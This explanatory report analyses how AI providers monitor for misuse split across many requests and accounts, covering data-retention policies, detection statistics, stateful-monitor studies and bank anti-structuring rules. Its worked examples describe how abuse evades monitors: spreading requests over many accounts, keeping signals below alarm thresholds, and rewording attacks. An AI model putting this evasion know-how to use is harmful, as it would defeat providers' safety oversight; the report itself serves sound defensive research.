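Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention because they handle confidential information. OpenAI offers it to approved API customers and keeps their prompts and answers out of its abuse monitoring logs. Another option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps this text out of the logs but lets customers use features that store conversations. Under either option, OpenAI still retains images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

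The live layers still work for customers with zero data retention, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. The provider may still know how often an account sends requests, since account and usage data need not contain the customer's text, but it cannot reread last week's requests alongside today's.

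This would suit someone who splits a forbidden task into small pieces, but an anonymous visitor cannot choose it. Customers need OpenAI's approval and are responsible for making sure their own users follow the rules. The more likely danger is that someone, such as a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key, misuses an approved customer's access. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions cases of stolen customer credentials and says they are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

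Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even from business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model answers one version. A system that examines one request at a time may detect nothing unusual in the version that succeeds, but the attempt is obvious when that version is viewed alongside the hundreds that failed. The company also wanted to detect espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests.

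Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this rule, which by November 2026 also included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule applies on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own. Automated systems assess the stored text, and by default no employee can read it. If those systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless it has flagged the text or the law requires it to be kept.

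Anthropic expected customers to dislike the policy. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it warned of real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". In September it announced that eligible customers could temporarily use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention while it built a system that would let them store the records themselves. It later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. The offer covers customers' own internal business applications and certain products built on Claude. The live classifiers still check all their traffic.

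The rule is stricter for people who want fewer cybersecurity blocks. The Cyber Verification Program requires retention for everyone who joins, except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. This makes sense because relaxing the live blocks for these users means more misuse has to be caught in later review.

### Monitoring without reading

Both companies are trying to compare requests over time without keeping customers' text where their own employees can read it. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps the text in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal.

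OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It can impose what it calls Safety Retention when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Under another arrangement, OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted logs on its systems, which people may read only if the law requires it.

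Anthropic's planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will similarly let customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Anthropic will send the flags to the customer, whose staff will investigate them.

Having customers act on misuse alerts could speed up some responses. A bank's security team, for example, can call an employee to ask whether she sent four hundred requests at three in the morning, which Anthropic cannot easily do. But the reaction time depends on how quickly the customer reads its alerts, and a customer that is abusing the model has no reason to act on them. In that case, Anthropic would have to rely on its live classifiers and whatever else it knows about the account.

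Separate storage may also make it harder to detect a campaign that uses stolen access to several companies. Each company's records would contain only part of the activity, and that part might look harmless. OpenAI could compare the categories and severity of alerts from different customers, but it couldn't see the requests that caused them.

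## Can misuse in small pieces stay below an alarm threshold?

Many weak signs of misuse can add up to strong evidence if a monitor combines them. Detection theory, the branch of statistics for telling a faint signal from chance variation, provides a way to calculate how many signs a monitor needs and what happens when an actor splits them between accounts. The worked examples here use invented rates to show how these quantities depend on each other, and do not describe any real provider.

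### Why providers cannot simply lower the threshold

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its monitor catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It therefore raises 950 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

Because abuse is rare, most alarms are false. One account in 10,000 is abusive, but the monitor wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000. For half of the alarms to be correct, the provider would have to cut the monitor's false-positive rate to about the base rate of abuse, one in 10,000.

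Lowering the threshold makes this worse. If it raises the share of abusive accounts caught to 99% and the false-positive rate to 1%, the provider catches 40 more abusers but gets about 90,000 more false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are now correct. At ten minutes per alarm, review time grows from about 1,800 hours to nearly 17,000.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer break-ins. People tend to look at a low false-alarm rate and forget how rare the thing they are looking for is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) finds that the argument still holds and that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

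*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models built to spot malicious commands from attackers who misuse tools already installed on a computer. The models produced far more false positives than the researchers expected, a problem they later traced to the base rate. They still preferred too many alarms to too few, since human analysts could sift through them. That is reasonable when a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check, but less so when it cuts off a paying customer.

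### Splitting the same requests over more accounts

A provider can also wait for more evidence about each account. Suppose its classifier flags 5% of abusive requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones, and an account triggers the alarm when it reaches five flags. An account that makes 200 abusive requests gets ten flags on average and has about a 97% chance of triggering the alarm. An account that makes 200 ordinary requests gets one flag on average and has about a 0.4% chance.

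With 10 million accounts, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% still means about 35,000 false alarms. Raising the threshold to eight flags cuts these to about 90, and the monitor still catches 79% of the abusers. Nearly nine in ten alarms are then correct. A classifier that misses 95% of abusive requests can therefore support quite a good monitor, as long as it can check 200 requests per account.

This calculation assumes that flags are independent, but a novelist writing a thriller about hackers may trigger the classifier repeatedly for the same innocent reason. False alarms would therefore be more common in practice than calculated here.

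If the actor spreads the same 200 requests over 40 accounts, each account sends only five. At the original threshold of five flags, an account raises an alarm only if the classifier flags all five requests. The chance of that is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. Over all 40 accounts, the chance of any alarm is about 1 in 80,000.

| Accounts | Requests in each | Chance of at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|
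| 1 | 200 | 97% |
| 2 | 100 | 81% |
| 4 | 50 | 35% |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 5 | 0.001% |

The classifier produces ten flags on average in every row, but the monitor fails in the lower rows because it keeps a separate count for each account. Even when an alarm sounds in those rows, it exposes only one account, and the actor can continue with the rest. Dev, who entered four crossword clues in each of his ten accounts, could never trigger this alarm.

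If the provider links the 40 accounts, it can add their flags together, and the chance of an alarm goes back up to 97%. But it is hard to know which accounts to link. Suppose there are 100,000 possible groups of accounts, each with 200 requests, and only one is a real campaign. About 350 of the innocent groups will reach five flags by chance. To reduce that to about one, the provider has to require eight flags, which lowers its chance of catching the real campaign to 79%. With a billion possible groups, it has to require twelve flags, and the chance falls to 30%.

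The provider cannot check every combination of accounts, since there are more than 10²³⁰ ways to choose 40 accounts from 10 million. It needs some other reason to suspect that accounts belong together, such as shared payment details, before it adds up their flags.

### How many requests a monitor needs

Another weakness of counting to a fixed number of flags is that an honest customer who makes 2,000 requests will collect about ten flags just because she uses the model a lot. A better monitor would also take into account the requests the classifier did not flag.

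Abraham Wald, a statistician working on wartime quality control in the United States, developed a way to do this in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations, here that an account is abusive and that it is ordinary. After each request, the monitor works out how much likelier the result is under the first explanation than under the second, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total:

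- a flag adds ln(0.05/0.005) = 2.30
- an unflagged request adds ln(0.95/0.995) = −0.046

So about fifty unflagged requests cancel out one flag. The monitor stops and raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper limit, or clears the account if it reaches a lower one. If α is the acceptable chance of accusing an ordinary account and β the acceptable chance of clearing an abusive one, Wald's limits are approximately

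upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α)  lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

With α = 0.1% and β = 5%, the limits are 6.86 and −2.99. Three flags in a row trigger an alarm, and 65 unflagged requests in a row clear the account. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 90 requests on average to reach a decision about an abusive account. A test that used a fixed number of requests would need about 210 for the same error rates.

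Wald's test ends in a single decision, but an account used honestly last year may be misused today, for example by a thief who has stolen its key. If the monitor just kept adding to the account's total, 1,000 unflagged requests would bring it to −46, and the thief could trigger twenty flags before it got back to zero.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple solution, which is never to let the total fall below zero. His method is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If *S* is the total and *ℓ* is the amount that the latest request adds, then

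*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₙ)

and the alarm sounds when *S* reaches a limit *h*. An ordinary account loses about 0.035 per request on average, so its total stays near zero most of the time. Once abuse starts, the total rises by an average of

0.05 × 2.30 − 0.95 × 0.046 = 0.071

per request. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written *D*, which measures how different abusive requests look from ordinary ones. If the two looked exactly alike to the classifier, *D* would be zero and the total would never climb steadily, however long the monitor watched.

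The limit depends on how many false alarms the provider can accept. If it wants at least γ requests between false alarms on average, it can set *h* to ln γ. The expected delay before the monitor detects abuse is then about

ln γ / *D*

For one false alarm per million requests, that is ln(1,000,000) / 0.071, or about 194 requests. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to errors in AI-written text, explains the formula by saying that the monitor must collect ln γ units of evidence and each observation supplies *D* of them.

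Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that no method can do much better than this once false alarms are very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he judged methods by their worst-case delay because no single method has the shortest delay for every possible starting time. Some improvement is possible when false alarms are less rare. Setting *h* to ln γ is cautious, and in this example it makes false alarms much rarer than one in a million. A provider that lowered *h* until the rate was actually one in a million would detect the abuse after about 135 requests.

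This delay is the statistical counterpart of reaction time. A raiding party gets away if it finishes before help arrives, and an actor gets away if the task takes fewer requests than the monitor needs. But the monitor's delay is measured in requests rather than hours, so going slowly gives the actor more time but no extra requests. Someone who makes 200 requests a day reaches the 194th within a day, while at ten a day it takes just under three weeks.

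That holds only if the total carries over from one visit to the next. Five requests can add at most 11.5 to the total, and the limit is 13.8, so a monitor that reset to zero after every five-request visit would never sound the alarm. Keeping the total takes little storage because it is one number per account, and the provider can keep it after deleting the text of the requests.

The delay also depends heavily on how often the classifier flags abusive requests. The table assumes that the classifier flags 0.5% of ordinary requests, that the provider wants at most one false alarm per million, and that the provider has tuned the monitor to the correct flag rate for abusive requests.

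| Share of abusive requests flagged | Evidence per request (*D*) | Requests before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 66 |
| 5% | 0.071 | 194 |
| 2% | 0.013 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 0.0019 | 7,100 |

Chloe types in two clues each morning, word for word. If the classifier flagged a fifth of them, the alarm would sound on about the thirteenth morning, when she had most of the puzzle. If it flagged only a twentieth, she would probably finish all forty clues long before the monitor had enough evidence, even though it kept a record of everything she had sent. Memory alone does not help against a short task, so the provider also needs a classifier that picks up more from each request.

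So far the actor's behaviour has been fixed. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an adversary who knows how rare the monitor's false alarms have to be and weakens the signal to match. If the signal is faint enough, the detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of ln γ. The monitor then takes about as long to flag the adversary as it would to flag an innocent user.

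Such an adversary's signal has to be very weak. With γ at one million, the classifier would flag roughly 0.51% of the adversary's requests, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. Ramtin and colleagues also calculate that if the damage done by each request is proportional to the strength of its signal, the total damage before detection grows only as the square root of γ. A monitor that allowed a hundred times as many requests between false alarms would therefore let through about ten times as much damage.

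### The square-root law

The same square root appears in research on steganography, the practice of hiding a message in something that looks innocent, such as a holiday photograph. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagines a criminal who hides a little data in each of many pictures on his computer. Investigators have a program that estimates how much hidden data a picture contains, but it makes errors. If they test the pictures one at a time, many will test positive even if the owner has hidden nothing. Ker worked out what investigators could learn by combining the results.

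Suppose the hidden data adds *s* to each of *n* readings, and the random error in a reading is typically of size σ. Added together, the readings contain a signal of *ns*. The errors partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low, so their sum is typically only √*n* × σ. The strength of the evidence depends on the square of the ratio between the two:

evidence = *ns*²/σ²

To keep this constant as *n* grows, the criminal has to reduce *s* in proportion to 1/√*n*. The total he can hide, *ns*, then grows only as √*n*. With a hundred times as many pictures, he can hide ten times as much data, which is a tenth as much in each picture.

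Ker ran tens of millions of simulated tests of this on 14,000 photographs. Detection was poor for ten pictures filled to 1% of capacity on average, for 100 pictures at 0.3%, and for 1,000 pictures at 0.1%. *ns*² is almost the same in all three cases, as the law predicts. Beyond that point, the false-positive rate fell very quickly as Ker added more pictures.

He also found that spreading the data as thinly as possible was not always safest for the criminal. For example, a test that only counts the readings above zero gives no extra weight to a very high one. So a defender who combines evidence in only one way may miss either a few strong signals or many faint ones.

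Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a similar law for radio. Alice wants to send Bob a message without a listener, Willie, noticing that she has sent anything. Bob and Willie each receive her signal mixed with random background noise. If Alice transmits with power *P* and the noise at Willie's receiver has power σ², each symbol she sends gives Willie evidence of about *P*²/(4σ⁴), so halving her power cuts the evidence to a quarter.

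Over *n* symbols, Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √*n* while keeping Willie's chance of error close to that of guessing. If she tries to send more, then as *n* grows, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can no longer read the message reliably. Willie can catch her simply by measuring total power, without knowing how she encodes her messages. So a provider's monitor could in principle detect a new kind of misuse from its effect on the total number of flags.

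Suppose a provider adds up the flags on a million requests. It expects 5,000 flags from ordinary use, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 70. Each abusive request adds 0.045 extra flags on average, so about 1,600 abusive requests would raise the total by no more than the usual variation. In a hundred million requests, about 16,000 abusive requests could go unnoticed this way. That is ten times as many, but their share of the traffic falls from 0.16% to 0.016%, as the law implies.

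A high total doesn't show which accounts are abusive, though, so it could justify an investigation but not a ban. Ker's investigators likewise learn that some of the pictures contain hidden data, but not which ones.

The law also rests on several assumptions:

- The monitor sees all *n* observations together. If it keeps 40 separate counts, each has only a fortieth of the observations.
- The observations are independent, and the monitor knows what the background normally looks like.
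- The actor cannot imitate the background perfectly.
- Every hidden piece leaves some trace. If some leave almost none, the actor can put more into those.

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because under other reasonable models the hidden amount can grow in proportion to *n*.

The last assumption fails in practice for photographs. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) measured how much data a sender could hide when both sides used the same modern detector. The amount grew roughly as the number of photographs to the power 0.8, instead of 0.5. At that rate, a hundred times as many photographs can hold about forty times as much data. They attribute this to the many photographs that barely register on the detector even when full of hidden data.

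Requests to an AI model may well have the same property. Bert's question about other words for a small boat would probably leave almost no trace, yet the answer helps him solve the puzzle. If enough of a harmful task consists of questions like that, the provider is less safe than the square-root law implies.

Dworetzky and Fridrich also found that when the two sides used different detectors, the amount the sender could hide generally grew more slowly, even if the sender had the better detector. A provider may therefore benefit from using monitors that outsiders cannot copy or test against.

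### When nobody knows exactly what normal looks like

The square-root law no longer applies if a sender has a complete statistical model of innocent pictures. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hiding Information in Noise* that the sender can then make altered pictures that match the innocent ones, and the hidden amount can grow in proportion to *n*. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* points out that in practice neither side has perfect knowledge of anything as complicated as digital photographs. People who misuse an AI model don't fully know what its innocent traffic looks like either, though some questions they need to ask may be ones thousands of innocent people ask anyway.

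The provider's uncertainty about its ordinary flag rate is probably the more common problem. That rate might rise because a university sets a computer security assignment, or because the provider gains a customer whose business is testing networks for weaknesses. A provider might, for example, believe the rate is 0.5% when it could be a tenth higher or lower.

| Requests added together | Abusive requests hidden by chance variation | Abusive requests hidden by a 10% error in the expected rate |
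|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 160 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 11,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 16,000 | 1,100,000 |

Chance variation matters more in small samples, but the error in the expected rate grows in proportion to the traffic and is far more important in large ones. About 1.1% of all requests could be abusive without the provider being able to tell from the total, and collecting more data would not help.

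Radio engineers call this limit the "SNR wall", after the signal-to-noise ratio. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, show that when the noise level is uncertain, a detector cannot reliably detect signals below a certain strength, however long it listens. The wall is a worst-case limit. Lau (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, accounts for how likely each noise level is and gets significantly different results from worst-case analyses.

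Ker had the same problem with his photographs. For some types of picture, his program's readings were too high by an average of 0.005 or more. That would hardly matter for a single picture, but it caused a great many false positives in the combined test, because a small constant error looks exactly like a little hidden data in every picture.

The limit may be less severe if the watcher can learn the background from experience. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which Willie measures the noise when Alice isn't transmitting. If the noise is stable, he can learn its level accurately and the square-root law applies again. But if another transmitter keeps changing its power at random, he can infer little from those measurements about the noise at the moment he cares about, and Alice can hide an amount proportional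 to *n*. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, Ker (2010) also finds a parallel to the law when the detector has imperfect knowledge of innocent material.

A provider can compare an account's activity with its own past. A bank's customer service tool probably gets much the same questions every week, so a small rise in flags would stand out. A general-purpose chatbot has no such stable baseline, because its users' questions change with the news and their deadlines.

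As another remedy, Ker suggests treating the background level as unknown and looking for pictures that differ from the rest. This would catch a sender who had filled a few pictures, but not one who had put the same small amount in every picture. Similarly, a provider that doesn't know its normal flag rate can still notice that one account, or one group of linked accounts, gets ten times as many flags as similar customers. But if it hasn't linked the accounts, and each has made only five requests, it has very little to compare.

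## How much better do monitors become when they remember earlier requests?

In most experiments, stateful monitors, which judge a user's requests together, beat monitors that judge each request or visit alone. The gain ranges from barely noticeable to very large, depending on what the monitor remembers and how well it can reason about that information.

### Early work on image classifiers

The idea comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Someone who can only send pictures and read the labels can search for a tiny change that makes the program mislabel a dog as a truck, but the search takes thousands of nearly identical pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that compares each new picture with earlier ones from the same account. It raises an alarm if the average distance to the 50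 most similar ones falls below a threshold, which they set to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. If the provider closed an account after each detection, an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to fool the classifier once. Attackers who disguised their pictures still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

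These figures are less impressive if accounts are cheap. The first attack sent about 14,700 pictures, so the detector flagged only 2% of them. *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a rival detector, also reports that the earlier method flags a small share of attack pictures, and describes it as vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports an attack that gets past Blacklight too. It adds that both detectors may flag harmless runs of similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera. Better tuning cannot remove this problem entirely. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), by Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, derives upper limits on how much such detectors can catch at a given false-positive rate.

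Misuse of a language model is harder to recognise by similarity because the parts of a forbidden task may not resemble one another. The monitor has to detect that they serve the same purpose.

### Remembering the most suspicious requests

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can do this. From 4,800 machine-written questions, they kept 50 on biology that safety-trained models refused, that weak models got wrong, and that strong, less restricted models could answer. The monitor had to distinguish requests meant to help answer these questions from requests meant to help answer milder ones, which models answer freely.

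They measured success by AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of harmful requests a monitor catches against its false-positive rate, at every possible threshold. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

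Llama Guard 3, a small standard filter, scored 0.60 when it judged one request at a time. Training it on examples from the same test raised its score to 0.76. Spread-out misuse remained harder to detect than overt attempts, on which the trained filter scored 0.89.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then added memory by giving each simulated user a history of 10 to 400 requests. The trained filter picked out up to 30 of the most suspicious, and a model read these together to judge the user. When the trained filter was also the judge, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at working out what the selected requests had in common. But false positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history.

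An AUC of 0.86 is also less useful than it sounds, because a provider can afford very few false positives. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless users follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of harmful users caught is then

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AUC | Caught at 10% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
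|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 31% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.86 | 60% | 21% | 6% |
| 0.96 | 88% | 56% | 27% |

For the earlier example of a provider with 1,000 abusers among 10 million accounts, raising the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 would increase the number of abusers caught from about 10 to about 60 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the table shows why a monitor with a respectable AUC can still catch few abusers.

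### Newer monitors and longer histories

Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 70B date from 2024, and newer monitors have scored higher. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to monitor simulated conversations between users and an AI agent. Giving it the whole conversation so far, instead of only the agent's current message, raised its AUC from 0.90 to 0.96. At a 10% false-positive rate, the share of harmful conversations it caught rose from 78% to 96%. The tasks differed from those of Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, so better monitors may not fully explain the higher scores.

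Memory did not improve the timing of the alarms. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Alarms from the monitor with the full conversation were well timed in only 17% of harmful cases, compared with 33% for the monitor without it. Most badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the full-conversation monitor often raised its alarm at the user's message, just before the agent's first harmful step. A version that read the full conversation but judged only the agent's actions reached 43%.

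An early alarm can still prevent harm, but it makes a block harder to justify to the user. Most monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step, so they would often have reported people whose attempts had already failed.

These tests covered single conversations, so they don't show what happens when a user logs off and comes back. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, using real ChatGPT conversations and simulated attacks spread over separate sessions. All three detectors used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

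| What the detector carried between sessions | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| A list of what the user had obtained | 75.0% | About 95% |

The third detector, Magnet, uses expert-written checklists of the components of each kind of harmful product. After every session, a model reads only the AI's answers and ticks the components those answers supplied. The ticks accumulate across sessions, and Magnet flags the user once a set share of any checklist is ticked.

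Suppose one checklist contained the forty answers to the forbidden crossword and the threshold was twenty ticks. Chloe, who asks about two clues a day, would reach it on the tenth day. Bert never mentions a crossword, but he would collect ticks too, because the words he needs appear in the answers he gets. A teacher who asked for lists of synonyms might collect a few by accident, but probably not twenty.

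Magnet caught only slightly more than the detector with a 20-message memory in the main test. Its advantage was clearer when histories were cluttered with repetitive material. It then caught between 62% and 73% of attacks, while the other detector caught as few as 43%. But a checklist works only for kinds of misuse experts have thought of. The ticks also never expire, so an innocent customer might gather enough over several years to trigger an alarm. A provider could let old ticks expire, but would then miss very slow campaigns.

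### Too much memory

Simply giving the monitor all the earlier requests may not help. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with 26 simulated attacks on workplace AI agents, each spread over about 25 sessions, and 28 innocent scenarios, half of them designed to resemble attacks. Azarafrooz, who works at the security company Intrinsec AI, then had a second model reword the attacks so that single sessions looked more innocent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the monitor throughout.

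| What the monitor read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on suspicious-looking innocent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message, in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The monitor that read the full record probably missed attacks because a few bad signs were hard to notice among many ordinary messages. No text was cut off, since the full record fitted easily within the amount the model can read at once. On the reworded set, this monitor caught five attacks that the session-by-session monitor missed, but missed six that the session-by-session monitor caught.

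The samples are small. The selected memory caught six reworded attacks that the session-by-session monitor missed, and missed one that the other caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. The drop in false alarms is encouraging, but 3 out of 14 is still far too many for a service with millions of users.

### Memory of other people's traffic

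A monitor can also remember requests from all accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one that groups similar requests as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a second model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the current one. About 99% of requests went through with almost no extra delay.

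With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of simulated cyberattack campaigns and interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% and interrupted 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 66% and the standard one caught 55%, and each interrupted about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. A real provider's traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks than either test did.

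Unlike most of these studies, this one let testers see how the monitor worked while they attacked it. Over two months, the six testers found, among other things, that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, which led to changes in the design. The monitor was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people who kept trying reused variants of the same prompt in new sessions.

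Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, went further and gave up judging individual requests at all. Their detector looks for model extraction, the copying of a model from its answers. It turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 incoming requests with past innocent traffic. The difference between the two, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

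MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within innocent traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets come from the same mixture of requests, the result is close to zero. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing batches of innocent traffic with each other, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

It wrongly flagged 0.3% of innocent windows. It caught every window that consisted entirely of extraction requests, 93.7% of those in which such requests made up a tenth of the traffic, and 59% of those in which they made up a twentieth. Window size mattered a great deal, as detection theory predicts. The catch rates below come from a test on five of the fourteen pairs of attack and innocent traffic.

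| Share of extraction requests | Caught with 100-request windows | Caught with 1,500-request windows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 93.6% |

This suits extraction because copying a model takes many requests. Someone who needed only forty answers would account for less than 3% of a 1,500-request window, which is below the smallest share tested.

The detector also depends on past traffic being innocent. When extraction requests made up 1% of the reference traffic, detection at the 5% level fell from 60% to 31%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 63% of innocent windows. A provider that had overlooked a long campaign might therefore count that campaign's requests as normal use.

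### What would carry over to a real service

No public dataset labels real abuse of language models, so researchers have to invent most of the abusive users. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated a whole service, including coordinated groups of accounts and the incomplete records that its safety team would hold. Lee scored a detector by the area under its precision–recall curve, which reflects both how many of its alarms are correct and how many abusers it finds. The detector scored 0.993 against the simulation's true labels but only 0.313 against the team's records. Many of its correct alarms counted as mistakes because the team had never identified those abusers. A real provider has only the incomplete records, so it may not be able to tell a good monitor from a bad one. The score of 0.993 is probably high partly because simulated behaviour is tidier than real behaviour.

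The size of the gains is also uncertain because the tests cover so little. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues used 50 biology questions, and Isak and Dressman's attacks covered two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary weapons. It is more certain that memory helps, since several teams found this with different models and tasks. Current monitors may also gain more from memory than the older ones did, since the larger model benefited more in the 2025 study. Providers can add payment details, timing and their own past cases, which most of these monitors did not have.

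A monitor with a false-positive rate that looks low in an experiment may still be unusable. If the rate were 1.5% per conversation and the errors were independent, a customer would have about an even chance of being interrupted at least once in fifty innocent conversations. A provider could use the monitor only to choose which accounts to examine more closely, but then each alarm would take longer to have any effect.

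Most of these experiments assume that each user keeps one identity, which is their largest difference from real use. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Isak and Dressman leave the case of users with several accounts to future work. For example, each of Dev's ten accounts would fill only a tenth of Magnet's crossword checklist.

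## How have banks and network defenders dealt with small, scattered abuse?

People were splitting up forbidden activity to stay below a threshold long before AI models existed. Banks responded mainly by adding small amounts together, network operators by finding a better sign of abuse, and companies that protect websites by reacting faster.

### Adding up cash deposits

Since 1972, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government to help investigators trace criminal money. Someone with $27,000 from selling drugs might try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 at each of three branches, which bankers call structuring.

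In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add such deposits together. eCFR's *Aggregation* sets out the current rule, which counts all of a bank's US branches as one. If the bank knows that several cash transactions in one business day are by or for the same person, and the total paid in or taken out exceeds $10,000, it must treat them as a single transaction. The three deposits then count as one deposit of $27,000, and the bank files a report.

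But the total resets every day, so a person who deposits $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday stays under the threshold. Congress had already made this kind of splitting a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids causing, or trying to cause, a bank not to file a report "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists penalties of up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

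The offence depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what she earned has done nothing wrong, but she commits a crime if she holds some of the money back to avoid a report, even if she earned all of it honestly. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the tax authorities had seized legally obtained money in most of the structuring cases it sampled. Congress restricted such seizures two years later.

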